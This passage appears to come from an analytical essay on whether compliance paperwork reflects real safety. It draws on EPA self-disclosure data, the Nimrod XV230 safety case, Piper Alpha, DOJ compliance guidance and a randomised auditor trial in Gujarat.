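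### Mostly missing paperwork

An EPA newsletter from 1998 described 600 violations that firms had disclosed. Pfaff and colleagues noticed that 511 of them came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites. The other 89 were failures to prepare plans to prevent diesel spills.

To find out whether this was typical, they compared the EPA's files on self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 with the agency's records of cases from ordinary enforcement.

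| Type of violation | Self-reported | Found through ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Everything else, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

About 58% of the self-reported violations came under a single provision, which requires firms to notify local authorities about hazardous substances on their sites. The most common provision in the EPA's own administrative cases, which bars discharging pollutants into water without permission, accounted for 11% of those cases but only 0.03% of the self-reports.

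The self-reported violations also looked less serious when Pfaff and colleagues compared fines. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a self-reported violation, $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in cases the EPA took to federal court. The gap also appeared among violations of the same law. Under the Clean Water Act, for instance, the average was $1,320 for self-reports and $12,912 in administrative cases. In two categories of chemical reporting, however, the self-reported violations carried higher fines.

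A missing report can matter. For example, firefighters entering a burning building need to know if it contains acid. Inspectors also choose what to look for, so their cases are not a random sample of all violations. The comparison is strong evidence that self-reports were no substitute for inspections, but it can't show what proportion of illegal emissions firms reported.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) reached a similar result with a case-control study comparing two groups of companies. The first was all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000. The second was a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Companies were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting requirements than for the more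 serious emissions or permit violations, and large companies were more likely to use it than small ones.

The pattern lasted, and more than half of the violations disclosed over the policy's first 25 years concerned the federal law on chemical reporting and emergency planning.

### Why firms confessed to some violations and not others

Pfaff and colleagues thought the way the EPA calculates the penalty explained the pattern of reports better than a stingy offer would. A stingy offer should have discouraged reports of every kind.

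Suppose a violation carries a total fine F, of which a fraction x is punitive. If the firm reports the violation and meets all nine conditions, it pays only the part that recovers its gains, F(1 − x). If it stays silent and has a probability p of being caught, it expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when p is greater than 1 − x, whatever the size of the fine. If the firm gets only the 75% reduction in the punitive part, reporting is cheaper when p is greater than 1 − 0.75x.

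| Punitive share of the fine | Chance of being caught above which reporting is cheaper, with full relief | With 75% relief |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| One third | 67% | 75% |

GTE's case is close to the first row. It had saved $52,264 by not filing the notices, and the punitive part of its penalty was $2.38 million, 98% of the total. A factory that has avoided buying expensive pollution equipment may be closer to the last row. It would confess only if it thought it was more likely than not to be caught.

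This explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports it. The EPA's files separated the two parts of the penalty in only seven other self-reported cases, and in five of those the firm's gain was 2% or less of the fine. The calculation also leaves out the cost of fixing the problem, and that cost widens the gap. GTE could send the missing notices cheaply, whereas a company that admits its factory's scrubber is inadequate has to buy a new one.

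The policy's conditions may also have kept emissions cases out. A discovery doesn't count as voluntary if the firm found the violation through monitoring that the law already requires, and many large polluters have to monitor their emissions. Pfaff and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, since inspectors were still finding emissions violations that mandatory monitoring had missed or that firms had not reported.

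The EPA seems to have refused few firms because of the bar on serious harm. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the agency as saying it denied relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020. Firms may rarely have discovered serious harm, or those that did may have kept quiet because they knew they wouldn't qualify.

Pfaff and colleagues also speculate that some firms confess to minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones, but their data can't test this. Even sincere confessions take up staff time, leaving less for serious violations. In 2015 the EPA reduced this burden with an online system that automatically processes certain routine disclosures. The system's response depends partly on whether the firm certifies that it met the conditions, so the agency gets little independent evidence that the firm has corrected anything.

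### Whether inspections bring firms forward

The formula implies that firms should confess to more violations when inspections make detection more likely. But Stretesky found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage self-policing.

His comparison group makes that conclusion hard to accept. Regulators had already caught all 551 companies in it, and they often catch companies by inspecting them. These companies had therefore probably been inspected more often than the average company, which could hide a real tendency for inspections to prompt disclosure.

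On balance, the evidence suggests that firms are more likely to report their own violations when they fear being caught. Paul Stretesky and Jackie Gabriel (2005) studied violations of the Clean Air Act and found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny.

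*Does the modernization of environmental enforcement reduce toxic releases?* (Stretesky, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) found no association between self-policing and toxic releases in the United States from 1988 to 2014. In national totals, changes in industrial output could hide improvements at a few hundred factories. But if most firms were reporting missing forms, their disclosures would be unlikely to reduce emissions much.

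### When firms kept their promises

A firm that uses the Audit Policy also promises to prevent the violation from happening again. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when firms that had committed to self-policing followed through. They looked for better compliance practices and results at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. The study period, 1993 to 2003, began before the policy existed.

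They found that facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-police if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance and threats put pressure on a firm in different ways, so the first two findings need not conflict. Suppose the EPA warns a furniture manufacturer that it will inspect and fine the firm unless it audits itself. The manager can end the threat by sending in an audit and a promise. After that, the promise has served its purpose, and the manager may see the audit as just something the firm had to do to get rid of the EPA.

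Regular inspections, by contrast, continue after the promise. They give the safety officer a reason to keep asking for money and remind managers that the government still cares about the rule. They also reassure the firm that its competitors can't save money by breaking the rule. Short and Toffel argue that regulators can strengthen or undermine a firm's sense that it ought to comply, and that an explicit threat can undermine it. That complicates responsive regulation, which relies on severe penalties in the background to make persuasion work, though a penalty that every firm knows about may have a different effect from a letter threatening one of them.

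Selection effects could produce the same result without changing anyone's motives. Suppose 100 firms come forward unprompted and 60 keep their promises. Threatening letters then bring in 100 more reluctant firms, of which 20 keep theirs. The proportion that follow through falls from 60% to 40%, but the number of firms that improve rises from 60 to 80. If the letters also discouraged the original volunteers, so that only 40 of them followed through, the total would fall back to 60. Before deciding to stop sending letters, a regulator would need to know how many additional firms improve because of them and how many volunteers stop following through.

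The third finding suggests that inviting the worst firms to police themselves may not reform them. These firms may lack competent staff, or their managers may never have meant to comply. They also have the most to gain from leniency if they expect to be caught again. The Audit Policy excludes repeat violations, but a firm with a long record of other kinds of violations can still qualify.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), a later article by the same researchers, is more encouraging. It found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Disclosing a missing form may therefore be a useful sign that a firm is improving, even if the form itself mattered little.

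Regulators treated disclosure as a sign that a firm was policing itself, and made fewer visits to firms that had disclosed. Toffel and Short thought the firms' improvement justified this. But as with ISO 14001 certificates, fewer visits could undo some of that improvement.

### The rise and end of Performance Track

The EPA offered lighter oversight more openly through the National Environmental Performance Track, a voluntary programme it launched in 2000. To join, a facility needed an environmental management system and a good compliance record, and had to promise improvements beyond what the law required. Members reported on their own progress. In return, they received public recognition and became a low priority for routine inspections.

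Officials called Performance Track the EPA's flagship voluntary programme and said it attracted top environmental performers and led them to improve further. It grew to more than 500 members. In late 2008, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a critical investigation of it, and the agency closed it a few months later, early in the Obama administration.

Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) that the evidence did not support the EPA's claims about the programme's results. They found that members were more inclined than similar facilities that hadn't joined to reach out to government agencies and community groups, but that environmental performance did not set members apart.

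This failure differs from the one in the Audit Policy's records. The EPA selected facilities whose managers enjoyed working with regulators, so it may have learned more about their public relations than about their pollution. Such a facility might keep every promise it made to the programme and still be no cleaner than a neighbouring one.

If the programme made facilities prove outstanding performance through costly outside measurements, few would join for a logo and fewer inspections. A bigger reward would attract more members, but it would also give mediocre facilities a stronger reason to look outstanding.

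### The enforcement behind the offer

A self-policing policy seems to need inspectors both before and after a firm confesses. Beforehand, the firm has to believe that someone else might find the violation. Afterwards, someone has to check that the firm has fixed the problem and is still looking for others. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

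The regulator could keep visiting a random sample of the firms that disclose violations, and could measure their emissions, including any the firms didn't mention. It would keep some of the savings from inspecting these firms less often. It would also learn whether firms that confess to missing forms have larger problems, which Pfaff and colleagues could only speculate about.

The degree of leniency matters too. Several US states went further than the EPA in the 1990s. Some gave audit documents a legal privilege that kept them out of court, and some gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed. Economists who studied these laws found that the privilege tended to reduce pollution, apparently by encouraging audits, while sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

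The EPA is now promoting self-policing while making some of its other enforcement tools harder to use. In December 2025, the acting head of its enforcement office told staff to encourage self-reporting and voluntary audits. The memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), also requires senior approval before staff begin negotiating a settlement that includes outside audits or monitoring. Findings of violation must be "clear and unambiguous", and staff must refer any doubtful question of law to more senior officials.

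The memo calls firm and swift enforcement essential, and it still allows immediate formal enforcement in emergencies and against firms that knowingly and repeatedly break the law. Critics expect less enforcement in practice. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency as retreating from its role in protecting clean air and water.

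Firms that report their own violations may be more sincere if the change in policy means they face fewer explicit threats. But if firms also expect fewer inspections, fewer violations will be worth reporting. When 75% of a fine is punitive and the EPA waives all of that part for firms that report, a firm can expect to save money by reporting if its chance of being caught is above 25%. If that chance falls from 30% to 20%, the firm can expect to save money by keeping quiet, even though the EPA's offer hasn't changed.

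## Written safety reports in high-hazard industries

British regulators require operators in several high-hazard industries, such as offshore oil and nuclear power, to write safety cases, which argue from evidence that their systems are acceptably safe. Major accidents in these industries are too rare for regulators to judge safety by counting them. Safety cases are the closest precedent for the safety documents that AI companies now write.

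A safety case has to establish more than an ISO 14001 certificate does, because its author must argue that the system's safeguards are enough to protect people. A sound argument would therefore leave no gap between the means (the safeguards) and the end (people's safety), but it is hard to tell whether an argument is sound.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes how safety cases spread. Until 1974, British safety law mostly prescribed solutions for individual industries after accidents had exposed dangers. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set general goals instead, and operators in dangerous industries increasingly used safety cases to show how they would meet them. Regulations extended the safety case requirement to military aircraft in September 2002.

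### The fire on Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when its crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

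Fuel had touched the cross-feed duct, a very hot air pipe, in a compartment low in the fuselage. The fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, though it may have leaked from a coupling between two fuel pipes. If it overflowed, the valve that released it and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no component failed.

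The Secretary of State for Defence asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. The ministry already had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before the fire.

### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was responsible for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

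BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" (the two groups overlapped), many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

Neither of the other two organisations caught this. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it approved BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

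BAE listed the fire risk from the cross-feed duct as Hazard H73 but left it open and unclassified. The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks, and it rated H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a connected hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

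### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so documenting its safety became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the aircraft was safe, but the early years were weaker evidence because the aircraft and its use had since changed. The original manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a connected air-conditioning system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Each of these three additions introduced a design flaw that contributed to the fire. The fleet was also ageing, and the air force used it more heavily from the late 1990s.

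The people who should have questioned the assumption had other priorities. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Full airworthiness audits ended, and the ministry removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. The project team leader said he felt "abandoned". In 1998, a review team had warned that the fleet had too few people for its workload, but critics within the ministry dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave held that these pressures partly explained the failures of the officers responsible but did not excuse them.

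### How the document differed from the aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several places where the safety case misdescribed the Nimrod. The last column of the table lists who might have noticed each error.

| Safety case | Aircraft | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | Anyone who checked the drawings or looked inside |
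| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducting cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, couplings were leaking about once a fortnight | Anyone with the maintenance records |
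| No mention that overflowing fuel could run back into the compartment | Fuel had run back along the fuselage and re-entered it before | Anyone who studied past incidents |

The estimate for leaks was especially poor. If it covered all the couplings on an aircraft, one leak a fortnight, or 26 a year, would imply a fleet of about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night. The discrepancy would be smaller if the estimate was for each coupling separately, but according to the manual it was still far too optimistic.

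Describing a fire suppression system that did not exist may have done the most harm because, as the manual points out, a reader who believed in it had less reason to think hard about how a fire might start.

### What a document reviewer could have caught

Safety work on the Nimrod had a means-ends gap and three policy-practice gaps. The first policy-practice gap was that the project team didn't follow its safety management plan. The second was in how BAE applied its internal procedures for this kind of work. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company admitted failings in applying them, accepted full responsibility and apologised. The third was that the safety case relied on a safeguard that the aircraft didn't have.

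But on the day of the fire, the crew followed their procedures, and the ground staff had maintained the aircraft correctly. If the fuel came from an overflow, as Haddon-Cave thought most likely, the case shows a means-ends gap, because fuel could reach a hot duct even when everyone followed every instruction.

A reviewer with only BAE's reports could have caught an important part of the gap between policy and practice by counting the hazards recorded as open or unclassified, which takes no knowledge of aircraft. To find the false statements, the reviewer would have needed a second source, such as the drawings, the maintenance log or a conversation with a pilot.

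The same reviewer couldn't have learned from the reports that fuel might run back along the fuselage, because BAE had missed that possibility. Finding it required someone who understood the aircraft to ask where overflowing fuel would go.

Catching the first gap might still have exposed the second. If the reviewer had refused to approve the reports until someone assessed H73, an engineer would have had to examine the compartment, and might then have noticed that it had no fire suppression system and asked how fuel could get in. Haddon-Cave was judging with hindsight after the fire, but earlier incidents had already revealed the fuel's route, so the danger could have been found in 2004.

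The reviewer would have needed to act before the project team rated hazard H73 tolerable. After that, the hazard no longer looked like unfinished work, and a later reader would have had to know enough about the aircraft to doubt the rating.

### The Review's wider criticisms

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's safety case was typical of a system that had "lost its way". Safety cases were too long, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and might never have seen the equipment. Staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, didn't know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

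He also objected that authors set out to argue that a system was safe when they should have looked for ways it might not be. Auditors then checked the process rather than the argument. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

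The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has found similar faults in other industries. When it reviewed real safety cases, it found assertions without supporting arguments, and major hazards that the writers had not identified and so never studied. However, HSE was describing the poor examples, and its list does not show how common these faults are.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had identified another problem in 2008. If engineers write the safety case after they have finished the design, an honest one may show that the system needs an expensive redesign. They are then tempted to write what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", in which they admit that something doesn't work as intended and explain why that is acceptable. Kelly recommended starting the safety case early enough for its findings to change the design.

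### What the Review changed

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases and call them "Risk Cases", to remind authors to look for danger. He said a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, and he repeated these six principles to the offshore industry in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). He also called for an independent regulator and a "questioning culture", in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you show me?"

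The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. But in its manual, written years later, the authority admits that safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The authority also kept the old name, "safety case", in the manual's title.

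Other industries still use the Review as a warning. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces Haddon-Cave's criticisms in its June 2026 guidance for inspectors and lists symptoms of a poor safety case. One is a "good news culture" that plays down uncertainty. Another is leaving a readily fixable problem to a future action plan with no firm dates, much as BAE did when it recommended further work.

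Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias, safety arguments written after the fact and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice. He proposes a method that makes authors look for ways the system may be unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended something similar 16 years earlier, which suggests that knowing about these faults is not enough to get rid of them.

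### What safety paperwork is for

The faults may persist partly because organisations need safety paperwork for other purposes. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may also prevent injuries, but an organisation can have good reasons to continue it even if it doesn't.

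They divide safety work into four types. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of their approach, summarises these types. In the furniture factory, a talk about how much the owners value safety would be social safety work, because it affirms a shared belief. Showing the inspector a certificate would be demonstrated safety work, and keeping the vapour log would be administrative safety work. Moving the meter into the pit would be physical safety work, because it changes the workplace.

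Rae and Provan's argument is a theoretical model, but a later ethnography gives it some support. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. They had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Many couldn't state an objective for their own tasks.

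An ethnography can't show how common this is, but it is evidence against the hope that a safety officer hired for show will gradually turn the job into real safety work. In the factory, she would more likely spend her days on the log than get the meter moved.

Auditing could correct this if auditors looked at the work itself. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae found that the corrections firms made in response to safety audits often left the real hazards alone. According to Peter Bateman, editor of the magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson found that audits missed the weak signals that precede disasters and served more as a source of comfort. The Nimrod's maintenance records contained such a signal, a leaking coupling every fortnight.

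Even a diligent author couldn't write a sound plan for a disaster that nobody knows how to manage. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans of this kind, such as those for cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea or evacuating cities before a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents". Planners made them plausible by comparing the disaster with something smaller that people had handled before. For example, they compared fleeing a nuclear attack to fleeing a hurricane. The plans reassured the public that someone was in control.

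The Nimrod's safety case failed in a different way, because engineers could have reduced the danger, for instance by not using the hot duct in flight. If nobody knows how to control a danger, better analysis can only lead the author to admit it, and few organisations could then get permission to go ahead. A reviewer can look for this problem in a plan by asking whether anyone has ever done what it promises on a similar scale.

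### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

The best-known argument for safety cases comes from the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator prepare a safety case, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992.

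Cullen saw the safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. An operator that worked this way would find problems the regulator had never thought of. The Nimrod team instead wrote its safety case to confirm what it already believed.

Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since 1988. But even if nothing had improved and such disasters happened once every 30 years on average, there would be more than a one in four chance of having none by 2026.

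Oil and gas leaks are more informative because they are much more frequent and a large one can cause an explosion. Reported leaks in British waters fell over the decades after the law changed. But the HSE began collecting detailed reports only in late 1992, as the new regime was starting, so there is no good record of earlier leaks.

Many other things changed after Piper Alpha. By the time the safety case law was in place, operators already had to fit emergency valves to stop a pipeline from feeding a fire, and the government had moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department to the HSE. Oil production later declined, so there was less oil to leak. And because the law applied to every platform, researchers can't compare British platforms that had safety cases with similar ones that didn't.

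The offshore record is therefore consistent with the safety case having saved many lives, but also with most of the improvement having come from the valves and the new regulator. It is evidence against the view that a regime built on written safety arguments must become mere paperwork and leave an industry no safer.

Experience in other industries doesn't settle whether safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the evidence for the method, asks whether they meet their intended needs, and what the intermediate steps look like when the process is going well or badly. Researchers could study those steps without waiting for accidents. They could count how often writing a safety case led an operator to change a design or stop an operation, and check whether the change fixed something dangerous. They could also give reviewers a safety case for a system with known flaws, let only some of them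 inspect the system and question its operators, and compare how many flaws each group found.

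## How regulators have tried to tell real compliance from cosmetic

A firm could often test whether its compliance programme works. For example, a bank that trains staff to report suspicious transactions could insert fake ones and count how many they report. Few firms seem to run tests like this, partly because a bad result could be used against them.

A test that exposes a weakness in a firm's compliance also creates a record of it, which prosecutors, people suing the firm or journalists may obtain. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) call this the "compliance trap" in *Testing Compliance*. Lawyers therefore tell clients to be careful. One questionnaire for legal check-ups comes with instructions to make no written notes and the warning "DON'T pass this around the office for comment."

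Firms also have internal reasons for not testing their programmes. The staff who chose a programme don't want to learn that it failed, employees may resent being tested, and many compliance officers have no training in designing experiments.

Regulators could require firms to test whether their compliance programmes work, but they rarely do. Garrett studied 254 agreements from 2001 to 2012 in which US prosecutors postponed or dropped charges against a company, usually in return for promises of reform. Only 54 required the company to evaluate whether its compliance programme worked. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that regulators have their own reason to avoid tests, since a bad result would show that they had imposed a useless programme.

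The engineering company Siemens is their main example. It paid more than $1.4 billion in bribes around the world, pleaded guilty in 2008, and agreed to $1.6 billion in fines and four years of supervision by two monitors. The monitors could inspect sites, interview employees and test the company's systems. When reporters sued for the monitors' reports, the US Justice Department opposed them, arguing in part that publication would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. A judge agreed that much of the material was commercial and exempt from disclosure. As a result, other companies could not use anything the monitors might have learned about preventing bribery, and outsiders could not check whether they had learned anything.

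Garrett and Mitchell also looked at what the 100 largest US companies publish about compliance. Seventy-six described their training. Ninety described some effort to audit or assess compliance, but almost all of these meant only that anyone could report a violation and a committee could look into it. Companies may run better tests in private, though Garrett and Mitchell say the compliance officers and lawyers they have talked to suggest otherwise.

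### A duty to test

A small calculation shows why a firm might avoid testing its compliance programme. Suppose a test costs 1 and has an even chance of revealing a flaw. Fixing the flaw would save the firm 4 in future penalties, but the written finding would help others prove past violations, which would cost it 3. On average the test is worth only 0.5, less than it costs. Testing would become worthwhile if the law kept the finding out of court, which would raise the test's value to 2. It would also become worthwhile if the finding could still come out but the regulator gave tested programmes a discount worth 1, which would raise the value to 1.5.

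Business groups and some scholars have proposed a privilege that would keep compliance documents out of court. Garrett and Mitchell think the idea is sound but hard to carry out. A multinational would need protection in state, federal and foreign courts, and the EPA already declines to honour the privileges that some states give to environmental audits. Opponents also fear that firms would use a privilege to hide wrongdoing.

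Another proposal is a compliance defence, which would let a firm with a good programme avoid liability. Few corporate cases go to trial, so the defence might rarely matter, and a court would still have to decide whether the programme was good enough. Garrett and Mitchell would offer the defence, or a lower penalty, only to firms that could prove they had rigorously evaluated their programmes.

Garrett and Mitchell's main proposal is a compulsory report, modelled on the form US employers file about the race and sex of their workers. Each company would tell the federal government how it tested its compliance programme and what it found, in summary figures that left out individual incidents. The company could choose its own programme but would have to disclose its method and data. The report would stay confidential. The company could use it in its own defence, but nobody could use it against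 the company except to punish a failure to file or a deliberate falsehood. Garrett and Mitchell would start with companies listed on the stock market, and they hope that firms in the same industry would pool their results.

The proposal protects a firm's testing but does not excuse the violations it finds. That distinction is sensible, given the evidence from state audit laws that privilege tended to reduce pollution while sweeping immunity increased it. The proposal's weakness is that the firm chooses the test. A firm could satisfy the law by surveying its employees and reporting that 95% understood the code of conduct. Garrett and Mitchell themselves regard such surveys as a poor substitute for testing what people do. Unless someone judges the quality of the tests, the report could become one more compliance structure.

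### Questioning the programme

Prosecutors have to judge programmes whether or not anyone has tested them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is a guide to the questions they may ask. The department's Fraud Section issued the first version in 2017, and the Criminal Division last revised the general guidance in September 2024. It has three main questions:

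1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the firm apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

The second question is mostly about policy-practice gaps. The first and third could uncover a means-ends gap, if the prosecutor knows enough about the business to recognise one.

The guidance breaks these down into more specific questions. Prosecutors compare the money and technology the firm gives its compliance staff with what it spends on finding new business. They ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need to spot violations. They look at pay, including whether the firm withholds or takes back bonuses after misconduct, and at whether it has disciplined senior and junior people alike. They can also ask whether the firm has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. Covington's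 *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists data, resources and whistleblower protection among the areas where the latest revision raised expectations.

Some of these signs are harder to fake than others. A firm can write a code in a week, but cancelling a profitable deal or taking back a top salesman's bonus costs it money, so a firm that wants compliance only for show has less reason to do it. Discipline is more ambiguous because a firm can sack junior staff to protect its managers, as Laufer warned, so a long list of dismissals may be a bad sign. Spending is ambiguous too. Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, reports that the head of the Criminal Division, Tysen Duva, told a conference that boards must approve ample resources for compliance. But a firm can spend a lot on training that changes nothing.

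A shortage of resources is easier to interpret. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the US government, and Wachovia had software to pick them out. According to the settlement that Garrett and Mitchell cite, the bank had set the software to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month because it didn't have the staff to review more. Someone could have found this problem quickly by asking how the bank had arrived at the number of alerts, but not by reading a description of the system.

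No published evidence shows that prosecutors who follow the guidance can tell good programmes from bad ones. The department doesn't publish its assessments, so outsiders can't check whether the firms it rated highly went on to break the law less often. Too few firms receive the sentencing credit for it to provide much evidence either way. The study that found no link between court-imposed monitors and later charges doesn't help either, because it tested a remedy and not the prosecutors' judgement. In the earlier worked example, a regulator had to recognise only one in six cosmetic programmes to make misconduct unprofitable, but nobody knows what share prosecutors recognise.

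The department could test the accuracy of its prosecutors' verdicts fairly cheaply. It could start by giving the same file to two teams of prosecutors. If they often disagreed, the verdicts could not be very accurate. If they agreed, the department could record the ratings and compare them with each firm's later violations, ideally ones that someone other than the firm had found. The results would still cover only firms that had already come under suspicion.

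Prosecutors' judgement matters more when the Department of Justice relies less on independent monitors after a settlement. In March 2026 the department adopted a corporate enforcement policy for all its branches. Under the policy, one group of companies can get 50% to 75% off the bottom of the guideline fine range with no independent monitor, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

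The department has also begun to apply this method to AI. On 3 December 2026 it announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", in *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) describes the phrase as the department's term for advanced AI.

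### Changing who pays the auditor

A regulator can require an outside auditor to check the facts, rather than judge the firm's documents. But the auditor has a reason to please the firm, because the firm is its customer. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports the trial.

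Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a science or engineering degree and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

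In practice the audits were cosmetic. A proper audit cost an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, but auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $210 to $320). At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them. Industry then went to court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports.

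The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them in the old system. For the other 233, they changed three things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
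- They sent engineers to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically within a week.

In the second year, they also paid the most accurate third of auditors 52,500 rupees per factory and the least accurate third 35,000.

Rechecking even one visit in five puts pressure on auditors, because the risk of being rechecked grows with each visit they fake. An auditor who invents the readings for a single visit will probably get away with it, but over ten such visits there is an 89% chance that at least one will be rechecked.

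The researchers also repeated measurements at factories in the old system, so they could check both groups of auditors' reports. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% did when engineers repeated the measurements. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors were still misreporting, but much less.

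Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that emissions were within the limit 29% of the time, according to the MIT Energy Initiative. The new system cut false reporting by 23 percentage points, or 80%, according to a policy brief on the trial, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, which leaves a rate of about 6%.

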